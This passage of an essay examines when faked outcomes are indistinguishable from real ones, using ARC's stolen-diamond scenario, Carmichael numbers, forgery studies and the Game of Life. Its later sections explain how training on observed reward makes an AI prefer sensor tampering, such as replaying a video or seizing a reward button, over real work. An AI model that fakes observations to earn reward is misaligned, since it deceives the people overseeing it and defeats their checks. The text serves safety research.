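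The word "safe" involves both facts and values. Whether the reactors at Hamaoka would survive an earthquake of a given strength depends on the ground and the buildings, not on the company's records. How small the risk has to be before anyone should call the plant safe is partly a matter of values, so two honest regulators could have all the correct measurements and still disagree about it.

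## Degrees of indistinguishability

A photograph taped over a lens and an atom-for-atom copy of a diamond could both fool the vault's owner. A sharp-eyed guard might spot the tape, but no test of the copied stone would ever show anything wrong. To compare such fakes, let T be a set of checks. Two outcomes s and s′ are *indistinguishable by T* if every check t in T gives the same result on both:

t(s) = t(s′) for every t in T

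Any set of checks sorts outcomes into classes whose members look alike, and adding checks splits those classes. The vault example had four outcomes: the untouched diamond (s₁), the glass replica (s₂), the empty pedestal hidden by a photograph over the lens (s₃), and the empty pedestal in plain view (s₄).

| Checks in T | Classes of outcomes that look alike |
|---|---|
| None | {s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄} |
| Camera | {s₁, s₂, s₃}, {s₄} |
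| Camera and scratch test | {s₁}, {s₂, s₃}, {s₄} |
| Camera, scratch test and weighing scale | {s₁}, {s₂}, {s₃}, {s₄} |

Adding a check never merges two classes of outcomes, because outcomes that already gave different results still do. With k yes-or-no checks there can be up to 2ᵏ classes, so ten checks could separate 1,024 outcomes. They may separate far fewer if, for example, all ten send their results down one cable, because a thief who controls that cable can set every result.

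The owner also doesn't need to tell every outcome apart. The weighing scale separates the replica from the empty pedestal, but the owner only wants to know whether the diamond is there, and the camera and scratch test had already established that. A class of indistinguishable outcomes is a problem for the owner only if it contains both good and bad ones.

### From a glance to any physical test

Larger sets of checks give a rough scale for fakes. Each row below includes the checks in the rows above it.

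| The bad outcome looks like the good one | A case in the vault |
|---|---|
| At a glance | A photograph covers the lens, with a strip of tape just visible at the edge |
| On all installed sensors | A glass replica of the right weight, in a vault with only a camera and a weighing scale |
| On any check people can afford | A replica with a skin of real diamond, which only a scan costing more than the stone would expose |
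| On any check people could make with machine help | An empty pedestal, with every record corrupted through physics that neither people nor their AI systems know |
| To any efficient algorithm | An empty pedestal, with the thief's enciphered instructions, which look like random noise, as the only trace in the records |
| To any physical test | A different diamond that matches the stolen one atom for atom |

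In the cases with corrupted or enciphered records, the vault's AI must also deceive anyone who goes to look, as Christiano and colleagues imagined. Otherwise, a person could walk to the pedestal and see whether the diamond is there.

Cheaper scanners would move the replica with the diamond skin up the scale, but no invention can change what "any efficient algorithm" covers, because that phrase already includes algorithms nobody has discovered.

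Only another diamond can pass every physical test of the stone. A photograph, a replica and a corrupted record all differ physically from a vault with a diamond in it, so some possible test would reveal them. Tests that examine more than the stone might also reveal a substituted diamond. If the thief burned the original, its carbon is now in the air, and an imaginary test of the whole atmosphere might find it.

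### Noisy sensors and limited computing time

Real sensors are noisy, so the same outcome can produce different readings on different nights. We therefore need to compare how likely the readings are under each outcome. The *total variation distance* d between two outcomes is the largest difference between their probabilities of producing a reading in any given set of possible readings. It is 0 if every set is equally likely under both outcomes, and 1 if a perfect test exists. If honest and faked nights are equally common, a guard who sees one night's readings can guess right at most (1 + d)/2 of the time. When d is 0.02, that limit is 51 per cent, barely better than tossing a coin.

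A fake can change the readings a great deal and still have a distance of 0. *Can We Spot a Fake?*, by Mendelson, Paouris and Vershynin, studies an adversary who sees the true data before altering it. Suppose a vault has 100 sensors whose readings vary independently around their normal values in a bell curve. Measured in standard deviations, the sensors' deviations typically form a vector of length about √100 = 10. The thief reverses every deviation, so a sensor that was 1.3 above normal now shows 1.3 below. This moves the data by about 20, but the faked readings follow exactly the same distribution as honest ones, because a deviation above normal is as likely as an equal one below.

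If the thief has to move the data much further than 20, a simple test will catch the result because it lies too far from normal. A thief who can alter only a few of the sensors is easier to catch. Below the threshold, Mendelson and colleagues prove that any test either raises false alarms or misses fakes at a rate close to 50 per cent or higher. The theorem covers only tests of the altered readings. An unaltered second copy of even one reading would almost certainly expose the reversal.

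A *computational* definition limits the time a test may take. Two families of outcomes are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient algorithm can tell them apart with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and an advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one divided by any such power.

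Outcomes can satisfy this definition even when they are very far apart statistically. Suppose the vault's log contains a million random bits on a night with no robbery, and a million bits of instructions enciphered with a 128-bit key on a night with one. A computer with unlimited time could try all 2¹²⁸ keys and check whether any of them produced readable instructions. Almost no random log would produce readable instructions under any key, so this test would almost never be wrong. But trying every key at a trillion keys a second would take about ten billion billion years. Cryptographers assume that good ciphers have no shortcut, because long efforts to find one have failed.

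### Small differences that add up

People often call two things indistinguishable when the difference between them is too small to notice. Unlike "same result on every check in T", this relation isn't transitive. Suppose the owner compares stones by hand and notices only differences of at least a tenth of a carat. A thief replaces a 1.00-carat stone with a 0.95-carat one, and later replaces that with a 0.90-carat one. The owner can't tell 1.00 from 0.95, or 0.95 from 0.90, but can tell 1.00 from 0.90.

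"Too alike to notice" is not transitive, because it can hold between a and b and between b and c without holding between a and c. "Same result on every check in T" is transitive, because if t(a) = t(b) and t(b) = t(c) for every check t in T, then t(a) = t(c) for every t.

The two are consistent because a comparison by hand needs two stones, while a check in T applies to one outcome. The owner can turn the comparison into a check by keeping a 0.90-carat reference stone. The 1.00-carat stone feels heavier than the reference and the 0.95-carat stone doesn't, so the owner can now distinguish two stones that felt the same when compared directly. An owner who only compares today's stone with yesterday's could gradually lose most of it without noticing, but a fixed reference would reveal the loss.

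Philosophers disagree about whether this applies to how things look. *Perceptual indiscriminability* defends Crispin Wright's proof that it does, which relies on the fact that unnoticeably small changes can add up to a noticeable one. Graff (2001), in *Phenomenal continua and the sorites*, argues that looking the same must be transitive, because if two things look the same then the way they look is the same. Even if she is right about looks, a thief could still steal something gradually by keeping each change in weight too small to notice.

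Statistical distances add up too. If each of 100 substitutions moves the readings by 0.01, the first and last readings could be a distance of 1 apart, which a perfect test would detect. Negligible computational advantages are safer for the thief because they stay negligible when added over any chain whose length is limited to a fixed power of the problem's size.

### Primes and Carmichael numbers

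In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Paul Christiano uses an analogy from number theory to illustrate a difference that one kind of check can never reveal. The analogy starts with the Fermat test, a quick way to check whether a large number n is prime. You pick a random whole number a below n, called the base, raise it to the power n, and divide by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always a. For example, 2⁵ = 32 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Most composite numbers (products of smaller numbers) fail the test, and most of the rest fail with a second base.

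A few composite numbers pass for every base. The smallest of these *Carmichael numbers* is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because of a coincidence:

1. If p is prime and doesn't divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by p.
2. For the factors 3, 11 and 17, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, and all of these divide 560.
3. So a⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by any of the three factors that doesn't divide a, and a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a.
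4. If a factor does divide a, then a⁵⁶¹ and a are both multiples of it.
5. So a⁵⁶¹ − a is a multiple of 3, 11 and 17, and therefore of 561.

Taylor, in *Primality Testing and the Miller-Rabin Algorithm*, gives Korselt's general rule that a composite n is a Carmichael number exactly when no prime divides it twice and p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p. A prime n passes for a simpler reason: its only prime factor is n itself, and n − 1 divides n − 1.

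If T consists of Fermat tests in every base, then 561 and the prime 563 are indistinguishable by T. One different kind of check can separate them. The Miller-Rabin test uses the fact that if n is prime, only 1 and n − 1 leave remainder 1 when squared. With base 2 and n = 561:

- 2¹⁴⁰ leaves remainder 67.
- 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, so 2²⁸⁰ leaves remainder 1.

561 can't be prime, because 67² − 1 = 66 × 68 is a multiple of 561 and 67 is neither 1 nor 560. The largest number that divides both 66 and 561 is 33, which gives the factorization 561 = 33 × 17.

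Some bases fail to expose a composite number in the Miller-Rabin test. Course slides from Rose-Hulman, an American engineering college, show that base 101 fails to expose 561 but base 83 exposes it. But no composite number passes the test for every base, and at most a quarter of bases fail to expose an odd composite. The chance that ten random bases all fail is therefore less than one in a million.

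Dividing by 3 is enough to show that 561 is composite, but trial division is impractical for numbers hundreds of digits long whose factors are all large. According to ARC, people had the Fermat test for many years before anyone found a robust alternative in the 1970s. Until then, an efficient way to distinguish large primes from large Carmichael numbers existed in principle, but nobody had found it.

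Carmichael numbers are extremely rare. Shallue and Webster (2024), in *Advances in Tabulating Carmichael Numbers*, counted 49,679,870 of them below 10²², or about one for every four trillion primes. Someone who tests random numbers will probably never find one. The danger comes from searching for a number that passes the Fermat test and has some other property that is rare among primes. Suppose a computer looks for a number above 3 that passes for every base and is a multiple of 3. No prime qualifies, so the first number it finds is the Carmichael number 561.

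### A predictor that doesn't know

In the vault, readings that show a diamond correspond to passing the Fermat test, a diamond that is actually there corresponds to being prime, and tampering corresponds to being a Carmichael number. People form the idea of "diamond" or "prime" from ordinary cases, where whatever passes is a real diamond or a prime. Then they search for plans that pass and also meet some difficult requirement, and the search turns up the exception, which passes without being the real thing.

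Christiano and colleagues had assumed that a predictor which correctly forecasts a faked picture must reflect the tampering somewhere in its calculation. The analogy suggests that this may be true but of little use. A computer that calculates 2⁵⁶¹ modulo 561 by repeated squaring can pass through 2¹⁴⁰ and 2²⁸⁰, which leave remainders of 67 and 1. Those remainders show that 561 is composite, but only to someone who knows that, modulo a prime, only 1 and −1 square to 1. A computer that isn't programmed to use this fact reports only that 561 passed the test.

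ARC says that such a predictor in some sense "doesn't know" whether the sensors have been tampered with, and couldn't answer truthfully even if that were its goal. Rewarding it for true answers wouldn't help if there were no efficient way to find them. It is unsettled whether real predictors could be like this. ARC knew of no clear example, but thought there was only about a 20 per cent chance that a general theorem rules them out and is strong enough to prevent sensor tampering.

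A theft may not be as well hidden as a number's factors. Good primality tests exist, so even in the analogy's own example, people can tell primes from composites. Being prime also has little internal structure, as ARC points out, while a theft involves a thief, a route and a stone that moves. A predictor that models these in detail would probably contain something people could use to recognise a theft. ARC itself calls the imagined situation extremely weird.

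If it did happen, the predictor's ignorance would matter for deciding whether the system had deceived anyone, but it wouldn't make the outcome any better for the owner. The pedestal would be empty whether or not the predictor could work that out, just as a large Carmichael number was composite before anyone had a quick way to show it.

### When only the history differs

Philosophers of art have long argued about copies that can't be told apart from the original. *Aesthetics, Experience & Discrimination* separates two questions that Nelson Goodman asked: whether two pictures can differ aesthetically for someone who can't currently tell them apart, and whether they can differ aesthetically if nobody will ever be able to.

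Goodman answered yes to the first question. If you know which of two pictures is the original and which is a forgery, you have evidence that there may be a difference you could learn to see. That knowledge changes how you should look at both, and looking now helps to train your eye. Irvin (2007), in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding*, stresses that Goodman was not arguing that forgeries are worse. A forgery could differ from the original and be just as good.

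His reasoning fits the case of Han van Meegeren, who passed off his own paintings as Vermeers in the 1930s. Experts accepted them, although even amateurs can now see that they look different from real Vermeers. While the fakes counted as Vermeers, experts compared new discoveries with them as well as with genuine works. Irvin argues that undetected forgeries can therefore also distort people's understanding of genuine works. A fake that gets into the reference collection makes the check less reliable, so later fakes pass more easily.

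Perfect doubles are a harder case for Goodman, because nobody can learn to see a difference that isn't there. He replied that looking can never prove two pictures are perfect doubles, since there might always be a difference nobody has noticed yet. Someone who says that only visible differences matter would therefore need evidence beyond what they can see to apply their own rule. This is awkward for the rule, but it doesn't show that perfect doubles differ in any way that matters.

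*Seeing a Work of Art Indirectly* describes Gregory Currie's view that an original and a copy differ aesthetically only if people can perceive a difference between them. The main objection is that people admire some things they can't see in the work, such as originality, which depends on what other painters had already done. Denis Dutton similarly thought that a forgery misrepresents an artist's achievement, much as secret drug use misrepresents an athlete's. On such views, two paintings could be identical atom for atom even though only one is a great achievement.

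### Originals and duplicates in experiments

*Art and authenticity* (2012), by the psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom, reports five experiments testing what ordinary people think. In one, 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same covered bridge. According to Jarrett (2012), in *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork*, people who read that two artists had painted the same scene by coincidence valued the paintings about equally. Those who read that the second artist had copied the first valued the copy especially low and the first painting especially high. In another experiment, with 256 people, hands-on work by the maker added much more value to a bronze sculpture than to a piece of furniture.

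In *Individualism and the Extended-Self* (2014), Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues asked 241 adults in the United States and India to imagine a machine that makes exact copies. Each person saw one object and rated the original and the copy on monetary value, how much they wanted to own it, and whether it belonged in a museum. The table gives the average of the three ratings, from 0 to 100.

| Object | US, original | US, copy | India, original | India, copy |
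|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting by a famous artist | 76 | 39 | 70 | 57 |
| President Kennedy's sweater | 79 | 29 | 60 | 49 |
| Dinosaur bone | 84 | 44 | 73 | 45 |
| Moon rock | 80 | 49 | 76 | 44 |

The gap for the sweater in India could have been due to chance. In a follow-up with 609 people, where the sweater had belonged to the respondent's favourite living celebrity, Indians also valued the original more, but the gap was again larger among Americans. So people in both countries care about an object's history, though how much depends on the object and perhaps on the culture.

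The copies kept about a third to four fifths of the original's rating, so most people didn't regard them as worthless. The ratings also mix what people want with what they think others would pay. Market prices depend heavily on what buyers believe about an object's history. According to Chicago Booth's *Why We'll Invest in a Banksy*, a street vendor in New York sold two canvases worth at least $150,000 apiece for $30 each to someone who didn't know that the artist Banksy had painted them.

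Liao, Meskin and Fletcher (2020), in *The Vanity of Small Differences*, avoided the problem of price by asking about artistic quality. They surveyed 286 visitors to an exhibition of Grayson Perry's machine-woven tapestries and 199 people online. In both groups, people who thought the tapestries contained more of Perry's "essence" also rated them higher. Thinking of them as unique made a difference only online. The museum result is only a correlation, because the researchers tried to change visitors' beliefs but had little effect. People who like a tapestry may be more inclined to find the artist's essence in it.

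Children similarly distinguish an object's materials from its history. Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom showed them a "copying machine" that was really a conjurer's cabinet. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, six-year-olds valued a copy of a silver goblet as much as the original, but valued a goblet that had belonged to the Queen more than any copy. A quarter of the children refused to let the machine copy the toy they took to bed every night, and most of the others wanted the original back.

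In all these studies, people knew which object was the copy. The studies therefore show that people value history when they know it, but they don't directly show how people would judge a swap that nobody ever discovered. The participants may also have doubted that the copy was perfect. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom showed children a machine that appeared to duplicate a live hamster. Most of the children thought that its physical traits had been copied, but Scientific American reports that about half doubted that its memories had been, and about 70 per cent doubted it when the hamster had a name. A child who prefers the original for that reason thinks the copy lacks something now, and isn't objecting to its history alone.

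### Where something is still lost

For an owner who wants a diamond in the vault, the loss is the same at every step of the scale before the last. Better fakes make it less likely that the owner will find out or that anyone will get the diamond back. The replica with the diamond skin is a partial exception, because someone who only wanted a hard, glittering stone might be happy with it.

At the last step there is a diamond on the pedestal, and whether anything is wrong depends on what the owner wanted. A manufacturer who needs a diamond to cut glass has lost nothing. An investor has also lost nothing, as long as buyers can never tell the difference. An owner who wanted the particular stone that belonged to a grandmother has lost it, as with the laboratory-grown swap.

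Relics are more like the grandmother's stone than the glass-cutter's, because people usually want them for their history. Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People* describes a small study in which 37 undergraduates read that somebody had duplicated an object and then destroyed the original. They were less willing to see the duplicate as a continuation of the original if the object was an artwork than if it was a tool.

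Replacing a person with an exact copy, unlike replacing a relic, could harm the original. Suppose a machine scans a sleeping child, painlessly destroys the body and builds an exact copy, which wakes up with all the child's memories. Philosophers disagree about whether the child has survived. If so, perhaps nothing bad has happened. If not, a child has died, which is bad for the child and not just for parents attached to the original. The copy would sincerely say it was the same child, and no examination of it could show whether that was true.

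## Whether tampering shows that values outrun human distinctions

Nobody who owns a diamond wants a thief to take it and leave a perfect picture in its place. That can look like evidence for a claim about human values in general:

1. People don't want the outcome in which the picture is fake.
2. People cannot draw the distinction between that outcome and the one in which the diamond is safe.
3. So people's values depend on distinctions they cannot draw.

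"Draw" could mean detect, state or understand, and the argument is valid only if it means the same thing in lines 2 and 3.

If it means "detect", the argument works. People who write wills, for example, care about outcomes they will never observe. Line 2 is true once we name a set of checks that the fake passes, whether one camera or every test people can practically run. It follows that people care about some differences they can't detect. This conclusion matters to anyone who trains a system on what people notice, but it is modest enough that even a hedonist can accept it.

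If "draw" means "state", line 2 is false, because people can state these distinctions in ordinary sentences such as "The camera is showing a recording" and "Somebody swapped the stone." Christiano and colleagues point out that such facts are not philosophically fraught and that they concern the outside world rather than what an AI is "trying" to do.

The stolen diamond doesn't show that human values depend on things nobody could put into words. A reader could easily reach that conclusion by accepting line 2 because no check reveals the theft, then switching to the other meaning in line 3. That conclusion would be much more worrying, because people could never ask for what they wanted or complain that they hadn't got it.

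### Why nobody can give an example

A better example would not support the stronger conclusion. It would have to involve two outcomes that people value differently but cannot describe differently, and anyone who explained how the outcomes differed would be describing the difference.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer faces the same problem. He expects an AI far more intelligent than people to have options to which our concepts are "an awkward fit at best", but a human writer can't give an example of an option that no human could have dreamed of. So he writes imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants as an analogy.

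In one memoir, the humans feel deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater near a colony. They start to farm anteaters, drop them next to colonies and spear them, usually in time. From inside the colony, each killing would look like a rescue. The ants have no concept of an anteater farm, and the humans couldn't explain it to them even afterwards. But the ants can object to the harm without understanding its cause, because some of the anteaters eat a lot of ants before the humans kill them, and the ants already mind being eaten.

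Even without an example, there are probably differences that nobody can state today, just as people who believed in miasma had no words for a virus. But those people would have cared about the virus because it caused fevers and deaths, which they could describe. The stronger conclusion requires a difference that matters apart from any effect people can describe, and the history of medicine doesn't provide one.

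### What "not what it seems" refers to

"Understand" is the hardest of the three meanings. If the vault's AI fakes the picture using physics that no human knows, the owner can say that the diamond is gone, but can describe the method only by saying that things are "not what they seem". Such a phrase is a *placeholder* for an explanation that the speaker doesn't have.

The phrase might be too vague to pick out anything, since in one sense hardly anything is what it seems. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that describes the world as constantly changing fields, while people think of solid, lasting objects. Someone asks whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago. If nobody has touched it, the AI should say yes, even though its own model may contain no lasting chair. But if somebody secretly swapped the chair at 7:05 for an identical-looking one, it would be plainly wrong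 to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. That explanation would be just as wrong if somebody had replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time, although people might disagree about whether it was still the same chair.

The placeholder therefore gets its content from an explanation people already have. The owner thinks the screen shows a diamond because light from a diamond on the pedestal reaches the camera, which sends the signal to the screen. "Not what it seems" means this explanation is false, even though the picture looks just as it would if the explanation were true. People can deny an explanation without having another to offer. A detective with no suspect still makes a definite claim when she says a death was not an accident.

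The table separates what the owner needs to know from what the owner can do without.

| | The diamond produces the picture | Something else produces the picture |
|---|---|---|
| People understand the method | A lock keeps the thief out | A photograph covers the lens |
| Nobody understands the method | The thief vanishes in a trap that no human designed | Unknown physics corrupts the computer's memory |

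Christiano and colleagues hold that the owner can reject a plan knowing only that it belongs in the right-hand column. If evaluators could ask whether the video shows what is really happening and got a truthful no, they could reject the plan without knowing how the tampering worked. The AI wouldn't have to explain it either. Christiano and colleagues would accept an answer that attributed the picture to chance or to something the owner couldn't understand, as long as it didn't give the normal explanation.

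But the owner shouldn't reject a plan just because its method is mysterious. The trap that makes thieves vanish is as mysterious as the corrupted memory, but it keeps the diamond safe. An owner who rejected every plan in the bottom row would lose much of the benefit of a more capable AI.

People sometimes can't agree whether they are looking at a fake. If they ask an AI for a strawberry and it builds one from scratch, they may have no settled view on which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry. Christiano and colleagues suggest asking about its history instead: whether it came from a strawberry plant, whether that plant grew from the seed of another, and so on, back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. These are ordinary questions, and the built strawberry fails the first one. However, a strict rule about history also rules out harmless copies that some people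 would happily eat.

The placeholder is least reliable when somebody tampers with the person judging. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips and picks a ten-second advertisement for you to watch. Five years later you decide that paperclips are wonderful and spend your time making them. You could look back over those years and find nothing that seemed wrong.

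Their tentative remedy is to compare you with the people you would have become after watching other advertisements. Before watching, you had no strong preference among the advertisements, and nearly all of these other versions of you think a life of making paperclips is a bad outcome. So you can object that you ended up wanting something you probably wouldn't have wanted otherwise, even if you never learn how the advertisement worked or that anyone chose it on purpose.

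Going by the majority can also give the wrong answer. Suppose most possible mixtures of gases would slowly drive people mad, and the normal atmosphere is one of the few that wouldn't. Most possible versions of you would then be mad, and your sanity would count as the oddity. Christiano and colleagues would therefore let the majority be overruled by evidence that one situation is closest to the conditions in which people have always lived. This seems sensible, but it requires a judgement about which conditions matter.

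### Blocks and rings

Christiano and colleagues also describe a toy world, John Conway's Game of Life, in which we can see exactly what its inhabitants can't. It is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, and each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and a dead cell with exactly three comes alive. All other cells die or stay dead.

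The inhabitants see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 region, and they explain these numbers by supposing that the world contains a few kinds of object.

| Their name for it | Live cells | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Stays still |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth |
| C | 6 to 8 | Flickers |
| D | 5 | Moves diagonally |
| E | 13 | Moves along a row or column |

They also have placeholders for confusing regions. They call a region "Active" if its count grows and shrinks, and "Stable" if it doesn't. They also know where objects usually come from. For example, they think an Active region turns into an A on 5 per cent of steps.

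The counts in this world are always accurate, so a thief can't fake a reading by interfering with a sensor and has to leave behind another pattern with the same count. Suppose the inhabitants' most treasured A is a two-by-two block of live cells. The block doesn't change, because each of its cells has three live neighbours and survives, and no dead cell nearby has more than two. A ring of four live cells around a dead one doesn't change either. Each live cell has two live neighbours and survives, and the dead cell in the middle has four, one too many to come alive.

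The block and the ring are the only patterns of four cells that stay still. A block fits into a region in 999 × 999 positions and a ring in 998 × 998. If the count in a region stays at 4 because the region contains only a still object, there are 1,994,005 possible outcomes, and the inhabitants can't narrow them down by watching longer.

Suppose a thief replaces the treasured block with a ring, while in another region somebody moves a block one cell to the left. Neither event changes a reading. The inhabitants have no words for blocks, rings or cells, but they can describe both events. They can describe the theft as "Somebody took our A and left something else that reads 4" and the move as "It has moved by less than we can measure". They would probably mind the theft but not the move.

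They could even learn to describe the ring by how it behaves near other objects. In the diagrams, O is a live cell and the vertical line of three is a B.

```
Block and B        Ring and B

. . . . O          . . . . O
. . . . O          . . . . O
. . . . O          . O . . O
O O . . .          O . O . .
O O . . .          . O . . .
```

Both diagrams contain seven live cells. On the left, the B keeps switching between horizontal and vertical, the block doesn't change, and the count stays at 7 forever. On the right, the dead cell in the third row and fourth column touches two cells of the B and one of the ring, so it comes alive, and the count rises to 8 at the next step. The inhabitants can't place a B this precisely, but after many chance encounters they might notice that Bs disrupt some As but not others, and give the two kinds different names.

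### Differences that nobody could ever state

The block that moved by one cell suggests a general principle, that a difference no person could ever state cannot matter to human values. The best argument for it is that hidden differences seem to matter only through something people can describe. The virus matters because people fall ill, and the corrupted memory matters because the diamond is gone. If two outcomes were alike in everything people could describe, including who was alive, who was in pain and who had deceived whom, it is hard to see what reason anyone could have to prefer one.

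How much this principle rules out depends on what "could ever" means. People can learn new concepts, as they did with viruses, so a century of research might let them state a difference that nobody can state today. If we also let people change their brains, almost no difference is certain to stay beyond them. Conitzer excludes such changes from his discussion. In another of his memoirs, a council of humans tries to work out whether ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light. He doubts that the question has a meaning, because ants that could understand it would have to be different from the ants we know. Similarly, what people would want with very different minds may tell us little about what they want now, which is a reason to leave such changes out.

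A difference nobody can state may also matter because it falls under a general description that people can state. A parent who asks a babysitter to keep a child from harm means every kind of harm, including kinds the parent has never heard of. Similarly, "don't fool me" covers tricks nobody has invented yet.

If externalists are right, the word "diamond" excluded glass even before people knew any chemistry. People can likewise object to being tricked without having a theory of every possible method of tampering.

 

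On this account, people whose vault is robbed through unknown physics draw the distinction that matters to them in general terms, even though they couldn't describe the method. This fits the tampering cases better than the claim that their values depend on distinctions they can't express. The account's weakness is that a general word helps only as far as its meaning is settled.

### When several translations fit

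The thief who left a ring left the inhabitants without an A if "A" means a block, but not if it means any still object with four live cells. Both translations fit everything the inhabitants have ever observed. Blocks form from random debris far more often than rings do, but some of the old As were probably rings. "A" may therefore cover two kinds of thing, as "jade" does.

This is the best case for saying the question sometimes has no settled answer. Wentworth and Lorell trace the general problem to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who popularised the point that two models can make the same testable predictions and still work quite differently inside. If nothing in the inhabitants' words, habits or history favours one translation of "A", there may be no fact about whether they wanted a block in particular. But under either translation, the object in the region today is not the one that was there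 yesterday, so the inhabitants have lost the A they treasured.

Two translations can also fit the observations equally well even though one is clearly wrong. Christiano and colleagues object that the prediction-matching method in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* fails in this way when somebody has tampered with the sensors. Suppose the AI's model contains a state in which the diamond is gone but the camera shows a perfect recording of it in place. The translation that best preserves the predictions turns this state into "the diamond is safe", because people will see exactly what they would see if it were safe.

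The mistake is easier to see if the recording skips. People can then tell that it is a recording, and the same method translates the state as "the camera is showing a recording". If the thief repairs the skip, the translation changes to "the diamond is safe", although the diamond is still gone. The owner would reject this translation if someone explained it, so two translations can fit the observations equally well without being equally good.

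Researchers disagree about how often an AI's concepts will fail to translate into human ones. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) attributes to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky the view that a powerful AI's concepts will be fundamentally alien in the places that matter. Wentworth gives this view a probability of about 10 to 20 per cent. Such an AI might try to keep "humans" around but define them in its own way, and replace people with something that met its definition and took fewer resources. Against this view, Wentworth and Lorell see ample evidence that people and AI systems tend to arrive at similar concepts.

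Some concepts may translate better than others. In a reply to Wentworth, Yudkowsky expects human and AI concepts to overlap most when they are used to predict the natural world, such as "electron", and least when they depend on the thinker's own workings, such as "easy to understand". If he is right, "There is a diamond on the pedestal" should translate fairly well, but "Things are not what they seem" may be harder because how things seem depends on the people looking at them. Another commenter thinks an AI that predicts people well will need many of these human concepts.

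Christiano and colleagues argue that an AI can keep people safe without settling borderline cases, because if it is ever unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. This works only if someone or something recognises that a case is unclear. Suppose a surgical robot returns a dog with its left and right sides exchanged, down to the shape of every molecule. A vet who had never heard of mirror-image molecules might find no disease and call the dog healthy, but it would starve because its body couldn't use ordinary food. If the robot did the same to a diamond, the owner would have no reason to mind. To flag the dog but not the diamond, an AI would have to know what people want from each, and it might not be able to learn that from a list of animals that everyone agrees are healthy.

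## Why rewarding observed outcomes pays for faking them

People can say they don't want a fake, but a system rewarded for what they observe may still earn the most reward by producing one. *Environmental goals*, an entry on the reference website Arbital, gives Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of an AI that should put an apricot on a plate. A person watches the plate and presses a reward button whenever they see an apricot on it. At first, the AI can earn the reward only by supplying a real apricot, so learning to earn it is the same as learning to supply apricots.

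That changes when the AI can do more. It might produce easily made fake apricots, press the button itself, change how the button affects the signal it receives, or take over that signal.

Arbital turns this into a toy problem for experiments. The AI's outputs are numbers, and early in training a limit keeps them between, say, 0 and 0.5. Within that range, the AI gets a reward exactly when there is an apricot. Outputs outside the range can change other things in its surroundings, and some of those changes bring the reward more easily, without an apricot. Ordinary training would probably produce an AI that makes apricots while the limit is on and stops once the limit is removed. Nobody could predict the switch from its early behaviour, because an AI pursuing apricots and one pursuing the reward would behave identically until then.

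### Guarding the diamond or replaying a video

The same choice arises in the vault. Suppose keeping the diamond is worth 100 to the owner, so the owner pays the system 100 for a picture of the diamond in place. Guarding the diamond costs the system 10 and works 90 per cent of the time. When it fails, the camera shows an empty pedestal. Replaying an old video costs the system 2 and convinces the owner 99 per cent of the time, but the thief gets the diamond.

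| Plan | Good picture | Cost | Observed payoff | True payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the diamond | 90% | 10 | 0.90 × 100 − 10 = 80 | 80 |
| Replay a video | 99% | 2 | 0.99 × 100 − 2 = 97 | −2 |

A system that picks the higher observed payoff replays the video. It doesn't need any wish to deceive the owner.

Better guarding alone wouldn't change this, since even a perfect guard who cost 10 would earn only 90. Without that improvement, guarding would earn more than faking only if the video cost more than 19 or convinced the owner less than 82 per cent of the time. The owner could also fine the system for every replay that fails to convince, but only one in a hundred fails, so the fine would have to exceed 1,700 for guarding to earn more.

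The owner can't solve the problem by rating pictures more sceptically either. Let x be the rating for a picture of the diamond and y the rating for an empty pedestal, and ignore the costs. Guarding earns 0.9x + 0.1y on average, the video earns 0.99x + 0.01y, and leaving the door open for the thief earns y. The video earns the most if x is greater than y, and the open door earns the most if y is greater than x, so no choice of ratings makes guarding earn more than both alternatives. Lang and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure to show that sometimes no way of judging observations leads to the best behaviour.

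### What standard training maximises

Lang and colleagues also prove a general result about RLHF. They call the system's rule for choosing actions its *policy*. As the system acts, the world passes through a sequence of states, s. The sequence's *return*, G(s), is its total value to the person. A policy's true score, J, is its average return.

The person estimates the return from the observations O(s), by averaging over every sequence s′ that might have taken place, weighted by their belief B(s′ | O(s)):

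G_obs(s) = the sum, over every s′, of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

The policy's apparent score, J_obs, is the average of G_obs over the sequences the policy produces. For the owner who is 99 per cent sure the picture is intact, G_obs is 99 whether or not the diamond is still there.

Standard RLHF maximises J_obs, for the following reasons:

1. A person compares two episodes and tends to pick the one with the higher estimate. In the model, the probability of picking the first is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the difference between the estimates and β measures how consistently the person chooses.
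2. The learning algorithm works backwards from the choices. If β is 1 and the estimates are 3 and 1, the person picks the first episode about 88 per cent of the time, and from that figure the algorithm can recover the difference of 2.
3. The algorithm assumes that the person saw everything, so it treats this as a difference in true return. With enough comparisons it learns G_obs, give or take a constant.
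4. Further training looks for the policy with the highest average of what the algorithm has learned, which is J_obs.

More data doesn't help, because the result already assumes unlimited comparisons. The result also covers direct preference optimisation, a common alternative that trains the system on people's choices without building a separate model of the reward.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

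A person's estimate can be too high or too low. The *overestimation error* E⁺ is the amount by which the estimate exceeds the true return, and the *underestimation error* E⁻ is the amount by which it falls short. Each is 0 when the estimate errs in the other direction. Lang and colleagues use these to define two faults that a policy can have compared with another policy:

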